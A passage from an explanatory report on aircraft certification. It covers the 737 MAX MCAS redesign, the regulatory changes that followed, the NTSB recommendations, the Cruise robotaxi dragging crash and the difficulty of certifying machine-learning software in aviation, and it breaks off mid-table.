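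The European regulator, EASA, made its approval conditional on an independent, extended review of the design, according to Wings Magazine. It then required the same physical changes as the FAA, according to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return* (2021). AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Boeing, at EASA's insistence, committed to improving the aircraft further in the medium term. EASA's director had spoken of a third, "synthetic" source of angle-of-attack data, which a computer would calculate from other measurements. This source would allow a majority vote among the three and would be less exposed than a third vane to ice or a faulty repair.

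### A failure that needed quick pilots

The cross-check between the computers came from a test during the redesign. The certification team used Boeing's engineering simulator to reproduce two very unlikely hardware faults in a flight control computer's processor and memory. The FAA office supervising Boeing found the resulting nose-down movement of the stabilizer unacceptable. Boeing then reclassified the failures as catastrophic, according to FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). That report was written by specialists from NASA, the US Air Force, a government transport research centre and the FAA who had not worked on the original certification.

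The FAA described the condition as "extremely remote". That is rare enough for a hazardous failure but not for a catastrophic one, so Boeing had to change the design. In this case the assessment worked the way it should have worked for MCAS. A test cast doubt on what pilots could do, so the severity class was raised, which led to the change in architecture.

Each flight control computer now calculates the trim command and compares its result with the command the other computer sends. If the two commands differ for a total of one second, the computer blocks the other's trim commands. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer moves 0.27 degrees in that second, compared with 1.08 degrees in the four seconds once allowed for a pilot to respond.

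The cross-check is designed to catch hardware faults. It could miss a software error, because both computers run the same program and use the same input data for this comparison.

### The integrated assessment of August 2020

For the redesign, Boeing again assessed the flight control system and the stabilizer separately, using hazard assessments, FMEAs and fault trees. It also wrote an integrated assessment of the speed trim system that covered the systems that send information to MCAS and those that receive its commands. The FAA could then trace a failure from one system to the next in a single document.

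The FAA concluded that no failure of the speed trim system required exceptional skill or immediate action from the pilots. It also found no other single failure in the system that could be catastrophic.

The Technical Advisory Board found gaps in earlier versions of the assessment. These versions included no formal analysis of the spoilers (wing panels that can also affect pitch) in combination with the trim system and MCAS. Boeing had data on their effects but had not submitted it as evidence. The probabilities in the draft fault trees were also inconsistent. The board accepted the final version, dated 25 August 2020.

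After a meeting with the board in September 2019, Boeing wrote a document explaining how its two kinds of analysis check each other. The single and multiple failure analysis starts from a failed part and works up to the effects. If it leads to a dangerous condition that is missing from the top-down hazard assessments, those assessments are incomplete. The check depends on someone choosing to trace the right failure, and for the original MCAS nobody had traced the effects of a single vane reading high.

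The board's software review shows that a process check can miss a problem in the requirements. In May 2019 the board examined the development records and found no problems, but it had assumed that the system requirements were complete and final. A more detailed safety analysis then led Boeing to correct some of the requirements and add cross-checks. The suppliers had to modify the software again, this time to level A, the strictest.

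### The error in the fault tree

The board also reported a "design escape", a design error that Boeing and its avionics supplier, Collins Aerospace, had missed in their checks. The error involved the automatic stabilizer trim monitor, in the fault tree for a stabilizer runaway at low altitude. In its discussion, the board did not describe the technical fault or identify who found it. The board objected that nobody had analysed the root cause, so similar mistakes might remain in the redesigned MCAS. Boeing closed the item with a coordination sheet dated 19 June 2019 that referred to a root-cause analysis, which the board accepted.

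A monitor matters in a fault tree because it usually sits under an AND gate, so the runaway requires both a wrong command and a monitor that fails to stop it. To use invented figures, if a wrong command occurs once in a million hours and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of them, the runaway occurs once in a billion hours. If the monitor doesn't work, the runaway is 1,000 times more likely than the tree shows.

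This was separate from the error in the air data tree, which Boeing corrected nine days later. The board treated the missing AOA DISAGREE alert as another design escape and in November 2019 accepted Boeing's analysis of its cause.

A wider review of the stabilizer controls found that some of the wiring was too close together to meet a 2007 rule that applied to the MAX but not to earlier 737s. A short circuit could have affected two circuits at once, so Boeing rerouted the wires in 12 places.

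### Tests with airline crews

Boeing's flight and simulator tests of the changes came to more than 4,000 hours, and the FAA flew or simulated about 50 hours itself. The tests most relevant to the old assumptions used four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad. Each flew at least four of these seven scenarios in an engineering simulator:

- a vane error too small for the comparison to detect
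- a vane error of 40 degrees
- a vane that breaks off just after the nose lifts on take-off
- a wrong Mach number during an abandoned landing
- a wrong pitch reading
- a false trim command from a computer, with the autopilot on
- the same fault in manual flight

Engineers chose these failures partly from the FMEA and the single and multiple failure analysis. Nobody told the crews what to do. The crews faced the failed vane itself and the false warnings it causes, which Boeing's pilots did not face in 2012.

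The FAA concluded that the workload was manageable, but its description of the tests includes no response times or error counts. Four crews are also too few to measure a failure rate. Even if all four handled one scenario well, the true failure rate could be as high as about 50%, at the 95% confidence level. These gaps in the evidence matter less than they did for the original design, because a slow response no longer lets the stabilizer run to its limit.

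Boeing also changed the procedures. The runaway stabilizer checklist now also applies when the stabilizer moves "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions", which covers the stop-and-start movement that Rose found the old wording omitted. Under new memory steps, pilots control their speed with the thrust levers and relieve the column force with electric trim.

In 2019 the FAA's training board decided, based on an early version of the software, that pilots needed no simulator session. In 2020 the FAA and the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities required one that covered a runaway stabilizer, trimming by hand and a falsely high angle-of-attack reading on take-off.

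### What critics still objected to

A single faulty angle-of-attack vane can no longer make MCAS move the stabilizer, but it can still start the stick shaker and cause wrong airspeed and altitude readings on its side of the cockpit. A fully fault-tolerant angle-of-attack signal would remove these effects, because the aircraft could identify and ignore the faulty vane.

The FAA rated the remaining effects as only "major", based on simulator tests by FAA and Boeing pilots, the airline crew tests, and similar failures on the 737 NG. This evidence is better than what Boeing had for its original "major" rating, because the tests included the warnings.

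Some foreign authorities suggested letting pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in 42 simulated cases with six pilots. All six eventually managed it, but they could not do so while keeping their belts and harnesses properly fastened and attending to their other duties. One pilot had to leave the seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the noise but created new hazards that were hard to recognise. The FAA rejected the idea. EASA (2021) issued its own directive instead of adopting the FAA's, and that directive included an item on the stick shaker's circuit breaker.

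The alerts also drew criticism. Pilots must carry out the first steps of the unreliable airspeed checklist from memory, but the alerts that prompt them to use it are amber cautions, while red warnings are meant for emergencies that need immediate action. The FAA's advisory board wanted Boeing to give these alerts a suitable priority, but it did not make this a condition for returning to service and left the item open pending a longer-term commitment from Boeing. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an undated Senate Commerce Committee paper on the US Senate's website, goes further and argues that procedures and training were used in place of a redesign that would meet the current alerting rule. The FAA replied in effect that it had reviewed the alerts together with the new procedures and training and found that they complied.

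The same paper argues that the original MCAS broke an existing rule, 14 CFR 25.671, which requires an aircraft to survive any single flight-control failure without exceptional piloting skill. This is hard to dispute after the accidents, although the design had appeared to comply under Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

Another objection concerned the cutout switches, which on the 737 NG let pilots disable automatic trim and keep their electric trim switches. On the MAX, pilots cannot disable automatic trim without also losing electric trim, which leaves only the hand wheel. The advisory board recommended no change, because the checklist does not use the switches separately and improvising could make the situation worse. The board also asked about the wheel, which Boeing's data showed could take more than 50 pounds of force to turn. No regulation sets a maximum force, and the board accepted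 Boeing's analysis that turning the wheel did not require exceptional strength.

### Service since the return

Airlines resumed MAX flights in December 2020, and over the next four years no investigation attributed an accident to MCAS. In the best-known accident of that period, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. The NTSB found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing.

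This record is encouraging but a weak test of the redesign, because vanes rarely fail. At the rate Boeing reported before the accidents, a fleet of 1,500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have a false stick-shaker event about once every two years.

Flight experience alone could not confirm the target for catastrophic failures either. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once per billion flight hours, a fleet would need to fly about 3 billion hours without one. By 2020 the 737 NG fleet had flown about 190 million hours.

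## Which rules and standards have changed, and which have not?

The redesign dealt with one function on one aircraft, but the rules that had allowed the original design to be certified were still in force. Congress set out to change them with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020.

### What Congress asked for

Several of the act's requirements address specific failings in the assessment of MCAS. Section 115 requires the FAA to write regulations for manufacturers that modify an existing airliner. A manufacturer would have to assess how each significant design change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment after every later significant change. It would also have to give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. Boeing had not updated its analyses of MCAS beyond Revision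 C and had kept its assumptions in internal coordination sheets.

The act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a crew command, and about any poor handling that meets the regulations only because software corrects it. MCAS fits both descriptions, and neither depends on a severity class, so a "major" rating would not have excused Boeing from explaining MCAS to the FAA. The pilots' manuals must also describe such systems and the procedure for a malfunction.

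Congress barred the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond, but the ban takes effect only the day after the FAA issues regulations on the subject. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, quotes the text of the law. The regulations depend on an expert review. Congress told the FAA to start the review within 30 days, set no deadline for finishing it, and let the FAA decide which of its recommendations needed regulations. The FAA's main rule on safety assessment since then, published in August 2024, does not say how manufacturers should estimate response times.

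The FAA's progress on other duties is also uneven. In August 2024 it was still working on section 115 and cited a new, non-binding advisory circular as part of that work. The act gave the FAA a year to ensure that airline pilots with varying levels of experience take part in evaluations of new models. In 2023 GAMA still found no guidance on what counts as a qualified crew for these evaluations. From 27 December 2022, the act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, but Congress then exempted two versions of the 737 MAX.

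### The 2024 rule and its long history

The FAA's rule on system safety assessments took effect on 26 September 2024. It restores the written ban on single failures with catastrophic effects, which the FAA had dropped by accident in 1970. Manufacturers had continued to observe the ban, and a separate written ban for flight controls had remained.

The FAA regards the limits on hidden failures as the main change. If a hidden failure and one more failure could together be catastrophic, the manufacturer must first show that it is impractical to add further protection. Two limits then apply:

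- With the hidden failure already present, the chance of the catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
- The probability of the hidden failure itself must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

A design that only just met both limits would still exceed the overall limit for a catastrophe, because multiplying the two gives 1 in 100 million, which is ten times that limit. At least one of the two figures therefore has to be below its own limit.

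The FAA illustrates the first step with the loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767, on which a thrust reverser deployed in flight. Two failures had been enough to cause the accident. The FAA then required a third lock on the reverser, so that it would take three failures to cause another such accident.

Much of this advice was old. An advisory group of regulators and manufacturers started work in 1996 and by 2002 had drafted a new circular, which included the four severity classes that Boeing later used for the MAX. European regulators adopted the group's changes in 2003. A second group recommended the limits on hidden failures in 2010, and EASA adopted those in January 2020. The FAA published its own proposal in December 2022.

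By then, US manufacturers that wanted European approval already had to meet the European version. The FAA expected almost no extra cost because it concluded that most, if not all, of the provisions were already in effect through industry practice or earlier case-by-case decisions. For the same reason, the rule probably changed little about how manufacturers work. EASA had explicitly prohibited designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic since 2003, and it still approved the original MAX.

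### What the rule would have meant for MCAS

The rule's strictest provisions depend on the severity class. The table applies them to MCAS as Boeing rated it, "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in the wider operational envelope:

| Provision | Failure conditions covered | Effect on MCAS as rated |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe from a single failure | Catastrophic | None |
| Limits on a hidden failure plus one more | Catastrophic | None |
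| Hidden failures eliminated, or kept as short as possible | Hazardous and catastrophic | Little, because a false vane reading set off the stick shaker at take-off |
| Probability limits | Major, hazardous and catastrophic | The same limits that Boeing had used |
| Crew must receive timely information about unsafe conditions | Conditions that could become hazardous or catastrophic without correct crew action | Applies despite the "major" rating |
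| Aircraft must survive any single flight-control failure | All | Applies, but an older version already did |

The last two rows matter most because a manufacturer can't avoid either requirement by assigning a failure a lower severity class. The FAA had proposed deleting the flight-control requirement because the general rule on safety assessment also covers single failures. After commenters objected, the agency kept it, partly to stay aligned with Europe. The general rule bans only single failures that are catastrophic, so without the separate requirement, no single-failure test would have applied to an MCAS malfunction rated "major".

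Boeing could still have argued that MCAS passed both tests. It believed that pilots would correct an unwanted command, in which case the aircraft would survive the failure. The information about unsafe conditions can also come from the aircraft's own behaviour instead of a dedicated alert, and Boeing had counted on the turning trim wheel and the heavier column to provide it. Another new clause requires the aircraft to show when the pilots are near the limit of their control, and the FAA accepts the feel of the controls as one way of doing so.

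The rule also does not apply to all modified aircraft. The Changed Product Rule, which let Boeing leave the unchanged vanes out of its review, still determines when new requirements apply to a changed design. Generally, they apply only if the change is significant at the level of the whole product.

### How the new circular treats the crew

The circular that accompanies the rule, also from August 2024, goes further than the rule. Several passages address weaknesses in the MCAS assessment directly:

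| Weakness in the MCAS assessment | What the circular now asks for |
|---|---|
| Boeing assumed that pilots would notice and correct the malfunction | Verify that the indications appear whatever the cause, that pilots will recognise them, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time |
| The simulator tests left out the other alerts | Consider how the number of failure conditions affects the crew |
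| Boeing rated false air data and unwanted MCAS commands separately as "major" | Check whether several minor or major conditions are hazardous or catastrophic together |
| Boeing multiplied the failure rate by 1 in 1,000 for flight outside the normal envelope | Check that the failure and the flight condition are independent, or account for the dependence |
| Boeing regarded MCAS as similar to a function on a military tanker | List the differences and explain why the other system's service record is relevant |
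| AOA DISAGREE did not work on most aircraft without an optional gauge | Treat the loss of a failure alert as a failure condition in itself, normally "major" |
| Nobody had tested whether pilots would fully restore the trim | Justify the assumption, add a safety margin, or show that the result does not depend on it |

The last request might have helped most. If engineers had varied their assumption about how often pilots trim too little, as the simplified example given earlier does, they would have seen that the "major" rating depended on it, even without knowing the actual frequency.

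The FAA circular still gives credit for crew action on a yes-or-no basis. If pilots can recognise the indications and the workload is not excessive, the FAA lets a manufacturer assume that they will respond correctly. Specialists can make that judgment themselves, and the circular says only that complex situations "may" need confirmation in a simulator or in flight. Boeing did use a simulator in 2012, but it tested the wrong scenario.

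For these checks, manufacturers may also assume that, apart from the failure being indicated, the indications are fully available. This assumption is awkward for a fault like the one in the accidents, where one faulty vane both activated MCAS and corrupted the captain's instruments. A careful reader of the rule would count the corrupted instruments as part of the failure, but a manufacturer that again analysed them separately from the MCAS activation might not.

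### The industry handbooks

SAE International published new editions of its two handbooks, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, in December 2023, and the FAA tells manufacturers to use the latest versions. ARP4761A, which covers safety analysis, now describes safety assessments of the whole aircraft and a method for tracing a failure's effects from one system to others. Boeing had no such analysis for a wrong reading from a single angle-of-attack vane.

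The handbooks have changed less in their treatment of crews. Rose's slide does not name the source of the assumption that crews follow documented procedures. The source is probably ARP4761A, because the passage on the slide refers to the safety assessment process "described in this document". The purpose of ARP4761A is to describe that process, while ARP4754B covers development as a whole.

One can argue for such an assumption because a safety analyst cannot model every way a crew might ignore a checklist, and a separate regulation, 14 CFR 25.1302, already requires manufacturers to design cockpit equipment with crew errors in mind. But the FAA's circular calls for engineers to verify what the handbook allows them to assume, so an engineer who follows both has to find a way to verify it.

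In 2023 there was no agreed method for checking assumptions about crews in a functional hazard assessment. GAMA found that neither the American nor the European guidance contained a structured one. EASA had written a memorandum on the subject in 2022, and two SAE committees were preparing material that could be used in later editions of the handbooks.

### The NTSB's seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16, because Boeing had tested how pilots responded to a failure without simulating the other alerts that would accompany it. The table compares each recommendation with what the FAA and manufacturers have since done. It does not show whether the NTSB classifies each one as open or closed.

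| Recommendation | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about MAX pilots, taking all alerts into account, and change the design, procedures or training where needed | Largely carried out in the redesign and its tests with airline crews |
| A-19-11 and A-19-12 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners, and tell foreign regulators | The 2024 rule does not reopen the assessments of aircraft already certified |
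| A-19-13 | Develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots | Manufacturers had no standard method in 2023 and proposed to develop one |
| A-19-14 | Build those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions already allowed there | The 2024 circular asks for verification but prescribes no method |
| A-19-15 and A-19-16 | Develop standards for tools that help pilots decide which failure to deal with first, then require the tools on airliners | The 2020 act requires better alerting on new designs, with an exemption for the MAX |

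The three-second trim test described earlier is one assumption that remains in place. JATR had asked the FAA to reconsider the three-second figure for automatic trim systems, but the 2024 rule did not change that regulation.

When the FAA published the rule, it listed four NTSB recommendations that the rule addressed. They were from 1999, 2002 and 2014, and none was among the seven. In the 2014 recommendation, made two years before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, the NTSB asked for written guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA cites the 2024 circular as its response.

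### The manufacturers' case

GAMA's working group of human-factors specialists from aircraft manufacturers and avionics suppliers reviewed twelve reports and other documents on the MAX and the certification process, and made 15 recommendations. In the first seven, which are addressed to industry itself, the group called for methods of checking assumptions about crews, measuring realistic response times, choosing representative pilots and analysing human error. It also called for a training course and a way to feed experience from airline service back into hazard assessments.

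The group's main argument against new rules is that existing guidance already covers many of the official recommendations. For example, under the guidance on cockpit equipment, manufacturers must consider each item both individually and in combination with others. But Boeing had not applied the regulation behind this guidance to MCAS. Such a requirement offers no protection if the manufacturer can decide that a new function falls outside it.

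GAMA also objects to JATR's proposal that the FAA develop the methods of analysis. Under its procedures, the FAA approves a manufacturer's data and keeps no list of approved techniques, because even an established technique can produce a wrong result. GAMA adds that human-factors teams cannot test every failure, so safety engineers should help them choose the ones in which the crew's response matters most. This is a sensible way to limit the work, provided that the engineers do not choose only failures they already consider serious, because such a selection might have left out MCAS.

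The manufacturers' association GAMA concedes, however, that manufacturers should check their assumptions about crews for both changed and unchanged parts of an aircraft, and should include every cockpit effect of a failure. It also recommends that guidance on the Changed Product Rule take account of changes in the crew's role, procedures and training.

In the debate over the 2024 rule, manufacturers mainly wanted to avoid having to prove the same design safe in two ways, so they asked the FAA to match European requirements closely. Garmin, an avionics maker, objected to a proposed limit of 1 in 1,000 on a wide range of hidden failures because it would apply even when several more failures had to occur before anything dangerous happened. The FAA moved that limit into the circular as one possible way to comply, and kept it in the rule only for pairs of failures that would together be catastrophic.

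Alignment with Europe saves work but makes it harder for one regulator to go further. Canada's regulator wanted the definitions of "major" and "hazardous" to include how hard pilots have to work to keep control. That change might have drawn attention to the effort of holding the nose up against MCAS. The FAA replied that its definitions already covered the crew's workload and that changing them would make them differ from Europe's.

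### The critics' case and the Changed Product Rule

The severity class still depends partly on what engineers expect the crew to do, and it still determines how closely anyone examines the design. Rose argues that most analyses of the MAX identify the flawed assumptions without systematically questioning the methods that failed to catch them. The 2024 circular partly addresses this because it calls for evidence behind each assumption, but engineers can only justify assumptions they know they are making. Boeing, for example, never wrote down its assumption that a false MCAS activation would be continuous.

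The Changed Product Rule is another gap, because the 2024 rule amended only the design standards for airliners. Section 117 of the act requires the FAA to ensure that manufacturers evaluate changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft, to develop objective criteria for a "significant" change, and to hold mandatory aircraft-level reviews throughout certification. Under a newer FAA policy, manufacturers submit an outline of new and changed systems at the start of a project to modify an airliner. This should make the FAA's specialists less likely to learn about a function like MCAS late and in fragments, but it does not increase how much of the aircraft a manufacturer has to reassess.

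### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, were still awaiting certification when Congress passed the 2020 act. Both had the 737 family's older alerting system, so the December 2022 deadline for certifying aircraft with such a system threatened to end both programmes. AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reports that Boeing wanted to keep the same system on all MAX models. Congress granted an exemption that December.

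Boeing's argument has some merit, because a pilot who moves between two versions of an aircraft may misread alerts that work differently on each. But it favours the older design whenever a manufacturer has already delivered many aircraft in a family. A standard that applies only to new certificates will then never apply to that family, even when, as with the MAX, accidents have shown how badly competing alerts can distract crews.

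As conditions of the exemption, Congress required MAX aircraft to have an improved angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off false stall and overspeed warnings. AVweb describes the improved system as a third sensor, but according to the FAA (2025), Boeing proposed a "synthetic" angle-of-attack source for the MAX 10, of the kind EASA had asked for earlier.

The two changes address problems that the MCAS redesign left. Crews will be able to silence a false stick shaker without pulling a circuit breaker. Boeing says in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that the system will make false air data less likely and greatly shorten the checklist for an angle-of-attack problem.

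The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. According to CAPA's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026), the FAA required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engine anti-ice system, in response to the 2020 act and NTSB recommendations. The FAA (2026) said it carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and alerting. This is the FAA's account of its own conduct, but it describes closer involvement than on the original MAX, where the agency delegated its review of the MCAS safety documents.

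The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). Vasile (2026, *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*) expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

That approval triggered two deadlines for the rest of the MAX family. Under the FAA's terms, from October 2027 the agency may not issue an airworthiness certificate to a newly built MAX of any version without the two improvements. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to have them fitted to existing aircraft, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, which makes the deadline October 2029.

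Gulf News' *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) puts the existing fleet at more than 2,300 aircraft. The fleet would have about two false stick-shaker events in those three years if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, vanes failed at the rate Boeing reported before the accidents, and airlines left the work until the end.

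## Do the lessons hold for automated driving and machine learning?

MCAS caused harm while its software worked as specified. Boeing relied on pilots to correct it, and it gained authority after engineers had assessed it. Other kinds of automation can share these features. Machine-learning software, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that programmers write, also poses a new problem for the methods described so far.

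### Hazards from a function that works as designed

The car industry has one set of standards, ISO 26262, for electronic systems that fail, and another standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough. *Driving safety forward*, from the British standards body BSI, describes its subject as hazardous behaviour "in the absence of faults" and includes foreseeable misuse.

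The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies". Sometimes the specification is inadequate because its writers did not allow for some situation. In other cases the specification is sound, but the sensors or software cannot meet it in certain conditions, such as when low sun blinds a camera.

Where an FMEA asks how a part could fail, an analyst using ISO 21448 can assume that every part works and ask which situations the function would handle badly. The risk then has roughly this form:

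P(harm) ≈ P(situation) × P(function responds badly, given the situation) × P(nobody prevents the harm)

It contains no component failure rate. Engineers have to estimate how often the situation arises and test how the function responds, and they can only do this for situations they have thought of.

The MAX accidents involved both a faulty vane and an unsafe specification, so an analysis of just one kind of problem would have covered only half of the sequence.

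The standard excludes deliberate abuse of a feature and functions, such as airbags, that already have trusted design and testing methods. In October 2025, ISO moved the standard to the stage for documents due for revision.

### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident.

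The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side from a traffic light. The pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her back into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

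What happened next depended on how the software classified the collision:

1. The software detected an impact and looked up where the object had been just beforehand. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidars (laser sensors) could see only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane.
2. From this incomplete position data, the software classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one.
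3. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. For the supposed side impact, it selected a milder response, which was to pull over into the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in that lane, but the software's map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
5. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.
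6. Her body resisted the movement, and the wheels began to turn at different speeds. The software treated this as a loss of driving capability and stopped the car.

Without that last step, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and misidentified the lane, but pulling over was the designed response to those classifications. Exponent also found that the software's failure to keep recognising the object as a pedestrian made no difference to this response, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian. Cruise's design therefore allowed the car to keep driving itself after hitting someone, provided the software had classified the collision as this kind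 of side impact.

Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cites ISO 21448 in arguing that engineers must look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. In this crash, the car's poor view of objects close to it was an insufficiency of performance, and its permission to move was arguably one of specification. Better sensors would improve the view. For the specification, Koopman proposes a rule that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. This rule would help regardless of why someone's position was unknown.

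Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian after the Nissan did. Exponent concluded that it might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but Exponent's own figures suggest otherwise. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's impact would have prevented it. Software that braked in response to the Nissan's collision would have had about 2.1 seconds to give the command. Exponent's argument is stronger for human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

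The software's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan showed a possible collision between them, but the software considered only conflicts with the robotaxi when planning its route. Its learned model predicted that she would be out of the robotaxi's lane in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing that lane. That prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back into the lane.

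### What the investigations leave out

Neither report shows whether Cruise's hazard analysis had considered a person trapped under the car. Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators and left the safety of the vehicles to engineering experts. Exponent's review excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. It covered Cruise's reasons for the criteria on where a car may pull over, but that passage is blacked out in the published version. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, also notes that the technical analysis is heavily redacted.

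Cruise's engineers may have missed the scenario, or considered it and judged it too unlikely. According to Koopman, staff later used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through such an event. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

Public investigators of the MAX could trace individual revisions of the requirements and see where the safety analysis stopped. The evidence on Cruise comes mostly from reviews that the company commissioned, so it supports conclusions about the design but much weaker ones about the safety assessment.

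After the crash, Cruise calculated on 26 October 2023 that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of the collision software. If each of the 950 vehicles it recalled had driven 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the fleet would have had between one such collision every two years and about five a year.

### A backup with no time to act

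Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS malfunction within seconds. Contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to Cruise's car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over on its own.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a shorter 2024 article, suggests that the dragging could have been avoided by waiting for remote confirmation before moving or by keeping a safety driver in the car. Exponent's findings support the second suggestion, since it concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman also argues that a safety driver might have prevented the first impact by slowing down earlier, though this is less certain given the reaction times in Exponent's analysis.

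Waiting also has drawbacks. Stationary robotaxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way. But a short wait after a collision would add little to these obstructions, because collisions are much rarer than ordinary stops.

Pilots' measured reaction times do not transfer to remote operators, who have different information and controls, but assessors still need to check what people can realistically do. EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operation.

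### Software that changes every few weeks

Boeing expanded MCAS once without updating its safety assessment to match. Software in a driverless car can change far more often. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), for an earlier recall that April, covers two series of software versions whose names appear to be dates four weeks apart, 12 January and 9 February.

Frequent updates allow fast repairs. Cruise recalled the collision software on 7 November 2023, five weeks after the crash. By then it had installed a correction in its supervised test cars, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise said in the statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International that it expected to file further recalls as its software improved.

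Each update can also invalidate part of an earlier assessment. The public evidence does not show whether Cruise changed the pullover function after assessing it, so this crash is not evidence for or against the MAX lesson about functions that are expanded after they are assessed.

Aviation regulators currently deal with the problem by keeping learned functions fixed. The FAA distinguishes "learned" software, which stays the same in service, from "learning" software, which continues to adapt, and will at first approve only learned software. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that under EASA's guidance, even moving a model to a different computing platform requires reassessing which evidence remains valid.

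### Why development assurance does not fit

Development assurance gives confidence in software by controlling how people write and check it. A neural network, a common type of machine-learning model, contains large sets of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe where this conflicts with the existing standards:

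| What development assurance relies on | What changes with a neural network |
|---|---|
| A written requirement for each behaviour | Much of the behaviour comes from the training data |
| A link from each requirement to the code that meets it | People cannot interpret the individual weights |
| Tests that together exercise all of the code | Every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so one test can give 100% coverage |
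| Confidence that the tested program is the one in service | Engineers train the model on powerful computers, then transfer it to limited aircraft hardware |

A program might have one branch for high readings and another for low ones. Testers who use only low readings can see from the coverage figure that one branch has never run. In a neural network, a single low reading can run every part, so coverage can be complete even though high readings remain untested.

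Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained network still responds consistently to similar inputs, but nobody can read its behaviour from a specification. A reviewer of the original MCAS requirements could have read that the function reset after each trim input and asked what would happen if a vane kept giving a wrong reading. If a network had learned the same behaviour, the reviewer might have had no written statement of it to question.

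EASA's "learning assurance" extends the checks to data and training. Developers must show that their datasets suit the intended conditions, test the model on separate data, and give measurable limits on how well its performance carries over to new inputs. The FAA focuses more on the finished model. It expects evidence on six characteristics, including the expected error, the model's sensitivity to small changes in input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

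Training records and test results complement each other. A model can still be poor when its training records are good, and good test results depend on having tested the right conditions. But neither kind of evidence establishes that the intended behaviour is safe for the whole aircraft. The planned joint standard leaves that to the established safety assessment, which it keeps largely unchanged, including its severity classes and its assumptions about crews.

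### How far aviation has got

By late 2026, aviation had draft guidance and a few trial projects, but no finished joint standard for machine learning:

| Body | Progress | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Published a roadmap in 2024 and agreed on a way to approve one low-risk neural network | The roadmap sets no detailed certification rules |
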